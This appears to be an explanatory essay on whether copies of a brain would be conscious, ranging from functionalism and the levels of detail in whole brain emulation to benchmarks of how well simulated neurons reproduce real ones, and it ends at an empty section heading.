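# Where a copy of a brain might stop being conscious: grain, fidelity and substrate from living neurons to digital simulation

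## What does it mean for a copy to be functionally equivalent to a brain?

A copy of a brain is a system that reproduces some or all of what a living brain does, either in another material or as a computer program. Nobody has made one of a human brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places human-scale work at the stage of feasibility tests. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s over whether such a copy would be conscious, and much of the argument depends on what the copy would share with the original. People use "functionally equivalent" both for a replica with an electronic part for every neuron, which shares a great deal with the original, and for a program that produces the same speech and movements but may share nothing else with it.

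Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from access consciousness, in which information is available to a system for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. A copy that complains of a headache must have some internal state that drives the complaint, but the question here is whether it also feels pain.

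### Functionalism and its relatives

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simplified account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays this role. On this view, if a silicon state played the same role in an android, the android would be in pain too. Behaviourism, an older doctrine, defined mental states by outward behaviour alone, so it had trouble accounting for people who hide their pain or fake it. Functionalists can account for both because they include a state's links to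 other internal states in its role.

Computational functionalism is a narrower view, which holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Seth (2025) describes it this way in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he goes on to doubt it. A functionalist can reject this view. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, someone might think that the role of pain includes acting on hormones and keeping a body alive, which data processing can't do by itself.

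Both views rely on multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different states can all be the same kind of mental state. Evidence that a mental state such as pain occurs in several kinds of nervous system would not show that it can occur in any material, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

The last term to define is supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* puts it, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The entry's example is a forger who duplicates an El Greco down to the last molecule. The forgery must have the same colours as the original, because colour supervenes on the arrangement of the pigment. Authorship does not, since El Greco painted only one of the two physically identical canvases. Asking what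 consciousness supervenes on means asking which facts about two systems must match to guarantee that their experiences match.

### Four kinds of sameness

Two systems can match in outward behaviour, giving the same outputs for the same inputs. They can run the same algorithm, or procedure for getting from input to output (two programs may both sort a list of names correctly using different procedures). They can have the same fine-grained causal organization, so that each part of one has a counterpart in the other that depends on its neighbours in the same way. Or they can have the same physical make-up. Each kind of match is usually thought to guarantee the earlier ones but not the later ones.

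A very small machine shows how they can differ. It receives 1s and 0s one at a time and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Nobody thinks it is conscious, but it is a useful example because we can inspect every part of it.

One version is a feedback loop. The University of Washington's *CSE370, Lecture 21* builds it from a flip-flop, which stores a single bit, and an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The stored bit is 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". At each step, the gate combines the stored bit with the incoming bit, and the flip-flop stores the result.

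Another version is a chain of ten XOR gates with no feedback. The first gate combines a fixed 0 with the first input bit, each later gate combines the previous gate's output with the next bit, and the last gate outputs the answer. In shorter sequences, the unused places hold 0s, which never change the answer. Engineers use both designs. The University of Aberdeen's *Character Parity* describes receivers that use either XOR gates or a machine that steps between states to check transmitted characters for errors.

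The remaining version is a lookup table. It lists the answer for every sequence of one to ten bits, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. A register holds the bits as they arrive, and the device fetches the matching entry.

All three behave the same way on every input of up to ten bits. On an eleventh bit, the loop carries on, but the chain has run out of gates and the table has run out of entries. The loop and the chain plausibly share an algorithm as well, starting at "even" and switching for every 1. The table has no such step, since whoever filled in the entries did the counting beforehand. The loop and the chain differ in causal organization, because only the loop has a part that acts back on itself. A loop in silicon has the same causal organization as a loop of electromagnetic relays but is made of different materials.

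The line between algorithm and causal organization is not always clear. Some theorists of consciousness count feedback as part of the computation, while others count it as a property of the hardware that runs it. Chandaria and colleagues find that several leading theories, including those that make feedback loops in the cortex central, can be read either way.

### Parts, states and dependencies

The most widely used account of causal organization comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. To specify a system's functional organization, on his definition, one gives

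1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. the dependencies: how each component's state depends on the previous states of all components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous component states.

A physical system has the organization if one can divide it into parts with the right number of states and the right dependencies. Nothing else about the components matters. The loop has one two-state component, which depends on its own previous state and on the input. The chain has ten two-state components, each of which depends on its neighbour.

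"Depends" covers both what the system actually does and counterfactuals, meaning what it would have done had its input or state been different. Changing something inside the system can reveal these counterfactuals. Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which contains three 1s, so the right answer is "odd". After three inputs the running result is 0, for "even", and someone then flips a bit.

| Device | Bit flipped | Answer for 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Afterwards |
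|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | The stored bit, after the third input | Wrong | Every later answer is wrong until a reset or a second flip |
| Chain | The bit passing from gate 3 to gate 4 | Wrong | No effect: the next sequence starts from the fixed 0 |
| Table | The stored answer for 1, 0, 1 | Right | Wrong whenever the whole input is exactly 1, 0, 1 |
| Table | One of the bits waiting in the register | Wrong | No effect once the register is clear |

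Within a single run, the loop and the chain respond to the flip in the same way, which is a reason to say they share an algorithm, but they respond differently to lasting damage. If the loop's flip-flop sticks at 0, the device always outputs "even". If the output of gate 3 sticks at 0, the chain loses the contribution of the first three bits but still computes the parity of the rest correctly. In the table, corrupting the entry for 1, 0, 1 doesn't affect the entry for 1, 0, 1, 1, because no entry depends on any other.

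In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) revised their own theory because of cases like these. They had earlier defined a system's functional states by the outputs it would give to every possible future input. Under that definition, a lookup table, a looped network and the same network laid out as a one-way chain are all equivalent. They now think the definition is incomplete, and propose comparing systems by how interventions on their internal states, as well as on their inputs, change both their internal states and their outputs. This is a sharper test of whether two systems have the same organization, but it doesn't establish that the additional similarity matters for consciousness. Their result assumes that consciousness depends on this kind of organization.

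Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a "fine enough grain", has experiences of exactly the same quality. He argues for it by imagining silicon chips replacing neurons one by one. Grain is how finely one divides a system into parts and states. A description of the brain as two hemispheres that affect each other, for example, would be accurate but nearly useless. Chalmers considers a grain fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. He expects the level of neurons to suffice and allows that a coarser one might. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise, a sleeping twin would count as having the same organization as a waking one, and the principle would imply that they have the same experiences. Systems that meet both conditions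 are called functional isomorphs.

The clause sets a minimum that more than one description can meet. One such description treats the whole brain as a single component with an astronomical number of states. Its rules for moving from one total state to the next completely determine the brain's behaviour, but they leave out which parts act on which. Chalmers plainly has neurons in mind, but his wording alone doesn't exclude the one-part description, and the difference matters a good deal.

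### Simulation and emulation

Engineers have their own version of the distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by a state x that changes under a rule f and produces an output through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)),

where I is the input. A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. (The formula they print puts the tolerance on the states; their words put it on the outputs, and the later literature follows the words.) The simulation is also an emulation if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The internal dynamics are then the same, and the match in output isn't the work of a clever G.

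The lookup table is nearly a pure case of a clever G. Its F only adds the new bit to the register, and all the resemblance to the loop comes from looking up the answer. No relabelling can match the register's roughly two thousand possible contents one-to-one with the loop's two states. The table therefore simulates the loop for ten bits but does not emulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the more lifelike example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

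However, a definition that allows relabelling may count too many systems as equivalent. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems of three binary units each. They behave alike, and their eight overall states follow one another in the same pattern, but the units combine into those states differently in each system, so different parts act on one another. Under the formula, each system emulates the other two, but they are not equivalent in experience according to IIT, which ties consciousness to the way a system's parts constrain one another. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) construct a similar pair of tollbooth circuits, one with feedback and one without, whose internal states match one to one. Whether or not IIT is right, matching the states of the whole is a weaker condition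 than matching the parts, so anyone who thinks the parts matter has to add them to the definition.

A copy of a brain also can't be expected to match the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until two systems no longer resemble each other from moment to moment. Their softer standard requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then behaves in a way the original might have, though perhaps not in the way the original actually will.

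Neither report claims that an emulation would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", in which the emulation has the same kind of experiences as the original, as a separate criterion of success, but they set it aside. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness from their report.

### The critical level

The remaining question is which of these kinds of sameness consciousness requires. Chandaria and colleagues frame this in terms of coarse-graining, which means grouping together detailed states of a system whose differences don't affect some property of interest. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and ignore the paths of its molecules. The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest description that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. Two systems that look identical in any coarser description could still differ in whether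 they are conscious, and any finer description adds differences that don't affect consciousness.

A behaviourist puts the critical level at inputs and outputs, where a perfect lookup table would be as good as a brain. Computational functionalists put it at the algorithm. Others put it at the causal structure of the machine itself, so a looped network could differ in consciousness from its one-way equivalent. Biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness depends on properties of living brains or organisms and not on computation alone, put it lower still. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealization, since a theory may set conditions at several levels. In that case, they take the finest level that any of the conditions needs. They also allow for theories in which the material itself matters, whatever its organization. Asking whether any copy is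 conscious therefore means asking at which grain consciousness depends on organization, if it does at all.

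## What systems lie between a living brain and a discrete simulation?

Seven kinds of system fall between a living human brain and a device that copies only its outward behaviour. Some exist on a small scale, and others only in thought experiments. The table lists all nine, starting with the brain.

| System | What it keeps | What it drops | What physically does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Cells, chemistry, wiring, blood supply, body | Nothing | Living cells |
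| Living neural tissue in culture | Living neurons, their chemistry, synapses and local wiring | The body, the senses and the wiring of the whole brain | Living cells |
| Brain with some electronic neurons | All the wiring, and the chemistry of the remaining cells | The chemistry and metabolism of the missing cells | Living cells and circuits |
| Electronic copy | A separate physical part for each neuron, wired as in the brain | Living cells, metabolism, and any chemistry the circuits don't imitate | Circuits |
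| Molecular simulation | Numbers for the brain's molecules or their concentrations | Living matter and physical wiring | A digital computer |
| Compartment simulation | Numbers for each neuron's shape, ion currents and voltages | Also most of the chemistry | A digital computer |
| Spiking simulation | Connections, synaptic strengths and spike times | Also cell shape and the separate ion currents | A digital computer |
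| Rate simulation | Connections and average firing rates | Also individual spikes and their timing | A digital computer |
| Input-output copy | Outward behaviour | Any need to match what happens inside | Anything |

A few of the entries cover more than one kind of system. Living tissue in culture includes both neurons grown in a dish and slices cut from a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how researchers can keep slices of surgically removed human brain tissue alive, inject current into single neurons and trace the connections between them. A brain with some electronic neurons could have one artificial cell or billions. An input-output copy could be a lookup table or a program with its own complicated internal process. The table could not be built in practice, because covering one second of signals from a million nerve fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent in every millisecond,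 would take 2 to the power of a billion entries.

### Eleven levels of detail

The simulations in the table correspond to parts of a longer scale in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted that scale from one John Fiala introduced at the May 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their report. Level 1 is the coarsest, and each level from 4 to 10 adds detail to the one before it. The third column gives their rough estimate of how many times a program would have to update the model per second of brain time.

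| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | Nearest system above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level representations and how the brain processes them | No estimate | None |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, and their connections | No estimate | None |
| 3. Analogue network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 100 | Rate simulation |
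| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses | 1,000 | Spiking simulation |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages | 10,000 | Compartment simulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10,000 | Molecular simulation |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10,000 | Molecular simulation |
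| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join together | 10,000 | Molecular simulation |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 1 million | Molecular simulation |
| 10. Single molecules | Random behaviour and positions of molecules | 10¹⁵ | Molecular simulation |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | 10¹³ to 10²⁰ | None |

An input-output copy has no place on this scale, because even level 1 describes something about the brain's internal processing.

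Simulating a brain at a finer level takes far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain in real time rise from 10¹⁸ operations per second at level 4 to 10²² at level 5 and 10⁴³ at level 10. Coarser levels require more understanding of how the brain works. Physicists know a great deal about how molecules move, but nobody can yet write down what a whole brain area computes, so a modeller working at level 2 has to discover which facts about the neurons are safe to leave out.

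In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that whole brain emulation would require a resolution of levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture the full contribution of ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and the random release of neurotransmitter. Others put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

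The poll is weak evidence even about the detail needed to make a copy function like a brain, since the report names only thirteen participants. It is not evidence about consciousness, because the workshop left philosophy of mind aside. A participant could answer "level 4" and consistently believe that no copy at that level would feel anything.

One of the participants, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, objected to the report's approach to the question in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had asked him to set consciousness aside. He said that the 2008 report was not really a roadmap, because it concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address how to work out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals. On his account, one has to decide what a copy must reproduce before one can say how much detail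 it needs. His hunch was that spike timing would often be enough, but that an emulation would have to go deeper in some places or at some times. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed whether individual molecules need to be modelled as an open question.

### Scale separation

Choosing a level of detail only makes sense if one can leave out the finer levels. This is possible under what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller scale. It can arise when processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, time or energy, so that individual details of the small ones no longer affect the large ones.

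Their main example is a laser. Its atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field at the small scale, while a few patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay at the large scale. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without tracking individual atoms. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep affecting the large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow means simulating the small scale too. Digital computers have scale separation by design, since the exact currents in a chip don't matter as long as each one counts clearly as a 0 or a 1. This is why one computer can emulate another without modelling its electronics.

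In the brain, scale separation might occur between single molecules and their concentrations, or between the chemistry of a synapse and its effect on signals. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a simulation could model groups of neurons instead of single ones. If the brain had no scale separation, a simulation at any chosen scale would miss influences from smaller scales and could not be an emulation. Koene answered "Yes-ish" when asked whether the brain has scale separation. Even if it does, the level of detail sufficient to predict behaviour need not be the critical level for consciousness.

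### Simulating chemistry and electricity

The most direct molecular simulation would move every molecule according to the forces on it. A method that needs less computation ignores positions within a small volume and simulates only the reactions. Suppose the volume contains 20 free calcium ions and a protein with 5 free binding sites and 2 occupied ones. If each pair of ion and free site binds at a rate of 0.01 per millisecond, bindings happen at 0.01 × 20 × 5 = 1 per millisecond. If each occupied site releases its ion at 0.5 per millisecond, releases also happen at 0.5 × 2 = 1 per millisecond. The average wait until the next binding or release is therefore half a millisecond.

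The program draws a random waiting time with that average, picks a binding or a release at random (here with equal odds), and updates the counts. After a binding, there are 19 free ions, 4 free sites and 3 occupied ones. The binding rate falls to 0.76, the release rate rises to 1.5, and the program draws again. Two runs from the same starting point give different histories.

When there are many molecules, a modeller can replace the counts with concentrations and the random draws with a smooth average. Under the law of mass action, a reaction's speed is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the substances that react. If a is the concentration of free ions, b of free sites and c of occupied sites, then

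dc/dt = k₁ab − k₂c,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for binding and release. This has the same form as the random version, but it always gives the same history.

The average can mislead when the numbers are small. A concentration of 100 nanomoles per litre in a tenth of a femtolitre comes to about six molecules. Chemical networks with two stable states can act as switches, but Sandberg and Bostrom report that they become unstable in volumes below about a femtolitre. Synaptic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit, contain so few molecules that random fluctuations in their number matter. The law also assumes that molecules diffuse freely and collide at random, but inside a crowded cell they often don't.

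A compartment simulation leaves out most of this chemistry and calculates the electricity. Its core is the equation for the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, when calculating a single impulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

Here V is the voltage across the cell membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each is a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage E at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation and moves towards a value that depends on V.

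When input raises V, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings V back down. This rise and fall in V is the spike. It follows from the currents, so the modeller doesn't have to add a threshold.

To represent a whole neuron, the program divides it into segments short enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform in each, and sets the current between neighbouring segments in proportion to their voltage difference. In heavily branched cells, a segment may be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 segments per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the brain. The equation still averages over the many channels in each segment, so the model does not represent the opening of any single channel.

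### Spikes and time steps

A spiking simulation drops both the segments and the separate currents. The simplest common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −V + RI.

V is now the voltage above its resting value. RI is the voltage the input would eventually produce if the neuron never fired, and the time constant τ sets how quickly V approaches it. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to 0. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond for this neuron, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model even before the cell is divided into segments.

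Suppose that τ is 20 ms, the steady input is worth 20 mV and the threshold is 15 mV above rest. Starting from rest, the exact solution is

V(t) = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)),

which reaches 15 mV at t = 20 ln 4, or 27.7 ms.

In a network, the input changes constantly, and programs usually advance in small fixed steps instead. The simplest way to do this is Euler's method, which calculates the slope at the start of each step and assumes that it holds until the end:

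new V = old V + (step/20) × (20 − old V).

With steps of 5 ms, the voltage goes from 0 to 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67 and then 15.25 mV, so the neuron fires at 25 ms. With steps of 1 ms, the voltage is 14.99 mV after 27 steps, just short of the threshold, and the neuron fires at 28 ms.

Two errors shift the spike time in opposite directions. The true slope falls during each step, so Euler's method makes the voltage rise too fast and the spike tends to come early. But the program checks the threshold only at the end of each step, which delays the spike. The first error is larger with 5 ms steps, and the second is larger with 1 ms steps.

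If the neuron keeps receiving the same input, and the voltage returns to rest immediately after each spike, the differences add up:

| Method | First spike | Tenth spike | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 27.7 ms | 277 ms | 36.1 |
| Euler, 1 ms steps | 28 ms | 280 ms | 35.7 |
| Euler, 5 ms steps | 25 ms | 250 ms | 40.0 |

By the time of the tenth spike in the exact solution, the neuron simulated with 5 ms steps has fired eleven times. With 1 ms steps, the firing rate is only about 1 per cent too low, but the spikes still drift away from the exact times.

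Whether this matters depends on what the simulation is for. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama*, distinguish accuracy in a single spike train from accuracy in averages such as firing rates. They find that spike timing is most sensitive to error when the voltage is rising slowly as it reaches the threshold. In the example above, it rises by only 0.25 mV per millisecond at that point, so an error of 1 mV would shift the spike by about 4 ms. *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models* (2010) reports that in some more elaborate models, where the voltage rises without limit at each spike, the errors of fixed-step methods grow from one spike to the next.

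A shift of a few milliseconds can also change what a network learns. At some synapses, the connection strengthens or weakens depending on which neuron fires first, with a precision of less than 5 ms. If a weak signal from a second neuron arrives at 26 ms, it comes just before the spike in the exact solution, which would typically strengthen the connection. In the 5 ms version, it comes after the spike, which would typically weaken the connection. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that, to be safe, an emulation should resolve time to less than about 0.4 to 1.4 ms.

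A programmer can use a smaller time step or, for a neuron this simple, calculate the exact time of the next spike, 27.7 ms, and jump straight to it. Either method makes the program follow the equation more closely, but the equation itself may still differ from a real neuron.

Digital computers also round the values they store. With 16 bits, a machine can divide a range of 100 mV into steps of about 0.0015 mV. Background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical fields is on the order of hundredths of a millivolt, so it would mask rounding errors of this size. Partly for this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very unlikely that an emulation would need analogue hardware. Their judgement is about function, however, and someone who thinks that consciousness requires continuous physical change would object to steps of any size.

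### Averages

A rate simulation no longer contains spikes. Each unit has an average firing rate r, which follows an equation such as

τ dr/dt = −r + F(input),

where the input is the sum of the other units' rates, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, plus any signal from outside. The function F converts input into a firing rate. For the integrate-and-fire neuron above, F gives zero for any steady input up to 15 mV, about 36 spikes per second at 20 mV and about 72 at 30 mV.

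Two neurons that each fire 36 times a second have the same rate whether they fire together or alternately, so a simulation that tracks only firing rates can't represent the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom note that some mental processes, such as recognizing what one sees, take less time than averaging the spikes would. They also say the evidence that exact spike timing is essential was incomplete when they wrote.

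### Detail and machinery

The eleven levels measure how much detail a description contains. They don't specify what physically carries out the process, which can vary independently of the level of detail. An engineer could build an electronic neuron that follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equation or one that only integrates and fires. An electronic copy built from the simpler neurons would have about the same level of detail as a spiking simulation on an ordinary computer, but the two machines would be organized very differently.

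An electronic copy has a separate circuit for each neuron. The circuits all operate at the same time, and a signal passes directly between two of them wherever one neuron acted on another. In an ordinary digital computer, the memory holds numbers for all the neurons, and processors fetch, update and return them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum, with 68 billion spiking neurons, on 82,944 nodes of a Japanese supercomputer. Each node simulated about 820,000 neurons on average, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Programmers generally divide such a simulation to reduce traffic between processors, and the resulting layout need not resemble the brain's anatomy. Adding molecules to the model would make it more detailed without giving each neuron a physical part of its own.

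A molecular simulation therefore keeps more detail than an electronic copy but less of the brain's physical causal layout, so theorists will disagree about which is closer to a brain. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the algorithm has no reason to rank the molecular simulation lower, and may rank it higher because it would include any chemical computation that the designers of the electronic neurons overlooked. Someone who thinks the machine's own causal structure matters, as supporters of IIT do, would rank the electronic copy higher. A biological naturalist may think both are far from a brain because neither is alive, and that a slice of living cortex is closer than either. A behaviourist would rank the slice last because it can't speak or move.

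The nine systems are therefore ordered partly for convenience, and consciousness need not disappear at a single point in the order. Replacing neurons with circuits changes the machinery but keeps the wiring, whereas going from a molecular simulation to a rate simulation on the same computer only reduces the detail. A living brain and a rate simulation differ in both machinery and detail, so even if one knew that only the brain was conscious, one couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

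## How closely do artificial and simulated neurons match real ones?

Researchers have tested copies of single neurons most thoroughly, and the larger the copy, the less evidence there is of how well it matches. A good fit to a brain's spikes or behaviour can help show whether a copy has the functional organization its builders claim, and at what grain. Most arguments about copies assume that it does. A good fit is not by itself evidence about whether the copy is conscious.

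### Predicting the spikes of one cell

Between 2007 and 2009, neuroscientists held a series of competitions to predict when a real neuron would fire. *How Good Are Neuron Models?* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reports on the last one. *A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder* describes one of that competition's four challenges. Experimenters injected the same 60-second current 13 times into the cell bodies of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in rat tissue outside the animal. Entrants received the current and the first 39 seconds of each response, and had to predict the spikes in the remaining 21 seconds.

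The repeats matter because a neuron doesn't respond identically each time, and no model can be expected to match a cell better than the cell matches itself. One common score, which *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network* defines, takes this into account:

M = 2n_dm / (n_dd + n_mm).

Here n_dm is the number of spikes that coincide, to within a few milliseconds, between the model and the cell. The other two terms are the numbers of coincidences between different runs of the cell and between different runs of the model. Suppose two runs of the cell typically share 8 spikes, two runs of the model share 10, and a run of the cell and a run of the model share 7. The score is then (2 × 7)/(8 + 10), or 0.78. A perfect match scores 1, and a correction for chance sets the score of a random guess at 0.

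Simple models did well. Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues (2008) found that the best entries combined a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with one extra variable, such as a moving threshold or a tendency to fire less after firing a lot. But this doesn't show that simple models beat more detailed ones. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How good are neuron models?* (2013), nobody entered a Hodgkin-Huxley model in 2009, perhaps because some of these have dozens of parameters that are hard to fit.

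Later models scored higher, but their scores depended on which recordings they were fitted to. In *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics*, a generalized integrate-and-fire model scored 0.76 on six pyramidal cells, and a version with a more realistic threshold scored 0.83. When the researchers instead fitted both models to recordings made to measure how firing rate varies with input current, the scores on the same test fell to 0.49 and 0.75.

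The largest set of measurements comes from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. In *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (2018), Teeter, Iyer and colleagues modelled 645 neurons from the visual cortex of adult mice. They injected a randomly varying current into each cell, fitted up to five models to its responses, and tested the models on a second random current not used for fitting.

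Their measure is the share of the variation in spike timing, at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, that a model explains, divided by the share that repeated runs of the same cell explain. If one run of a cell explains 80 per cent of the variation in another run and the model explains 56 per cent, the model scores 70 per cent. The table gives the median scores.

| Model | Cells | All | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
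|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaky integrate-and-fire | 645 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| 2. Model 1 with realistic resets of voltage and threshold after a spike | 254 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| 3. Model 1 with slow currents after each spike | 645 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| 4. Models 2 and 3 combined | 254 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| 5. Model 4 with a threshold that also follows the voltage | 253 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

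Adding all the extra features to the simplest model raises the median by only about seven points. That gain is approximate, because the researchers could fit models 2, 4 and 5 to fewer than half of the cells. The type of cell makes a bigger difference than the choice of model. For one class of inhibitory neurons, identified by the protein parvalbumin, the median is already 93.1 per cent with model 1. For a group of neurons in the deepest layer of the cortex, it is 60.4 per cent with model 1 and only 63.6 per cent with model 5.

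Model 2 reproduced the voltage between spikes better than models 1 and 3 did, but its spike times were worse. Compartment models show a similar mismatch. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* reports that these models did relatively well on the same kind of noisy current, and that those with smaller training errors usually predicted spike times better, with exceptions in both directions. A copy can get closer to a cell in one respect and further away in another, so judging which copy is more accurate requires deciding which properties matter.

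Ten milliseconds is also too coarse to capture the order of spikes, and learning at some synapses depends on that order. A model could therefore score well on this measure and still learn the wrong things.

### What the dendrites add

All of these experiments injected current into the cell body. In a living brain, a neuron receives input at thousands of synapses spread over its branches, called dendrites. Teeter and colleagues note that treating a neuron as a single point is especially reasonable when both the current and the recording electrode are at the cell body. Their scores therefore don't show how well a point neuron would replace a cell that receives input through its dendrites.

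In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to reproduce the output of one neuron. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. The network received the same synaptic inputs as the neuron and had to predict the neuron's voltage and whether it fired in each millisecond.

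*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports how large an artificial network must be to match a simulated neuron. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a network with a single unit between input and output was enough. A detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex needed a network of five to eight layers. The 2020 version of the work used seven layers of 128 units each for this cell.

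Most of the added depth came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at excitatory synapses. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the voltage in that part of the dendrite, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets the cell combine inputs that arrive at different times. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the model, one layer of 128 units gave an equally good fit. One unit was still not enough, so other features of the cell also made it more complicated than an integrate-and-fire neuron.

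A smaller test shows the receptors' effect on a single dendritic branch with nine synapses, where the voltage that reaches the cell body depends on the order in which the synapses are active. A network with four units predicted the peak voltage for different orders with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula. A point neuron has no branches, so it can't use the inputs' locations to tell these orders apart.

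The reported accuracy is easy to overestimate. The researchers measured spike prediction by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike receives a higher score than one without. The seven-layer network reached 0.991, and the one-unit network for the integrate-and-fire neuron reached 0.997, but these figures are not the proportion of spikes predicted correctly. The integrate-and-fire neuron fired 2.1 times a second on average, which leaves about 998 empty milliseconds in each second. The researchers chose a setting at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the empty milliseconds, or about two false spikes per second, nearly as many as the real ones. Many of these false spikes are probably real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

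The number of layers is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller network that performs as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had almost levelled off at four layers, and that the seven-layer version used 9.2 million adjustable values to imitate one cell. A human neuron may need a larger network. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size predicted a modelled human pyramidal cell less accurately than a modelled rat one. In all of these studies the target was itself a simulation, so the networks would also reproduce the compartment model's errors about living cells.

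Even if the network matched the compartment model's spikes at every millisecond, its layers would not correspond to the cell's branches or channels. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how each neuron turns input into output could still accept the network as a replacement part, but someone who thinks it depends on what happens inside the dendrites could not. A better score would not settle that disagreement. The network also imitates a cell with fixed synapses, while a real neuron's synapses change with experience, and a replacement would have to reproduce those changes too.

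### Electronic neurons in living circuits

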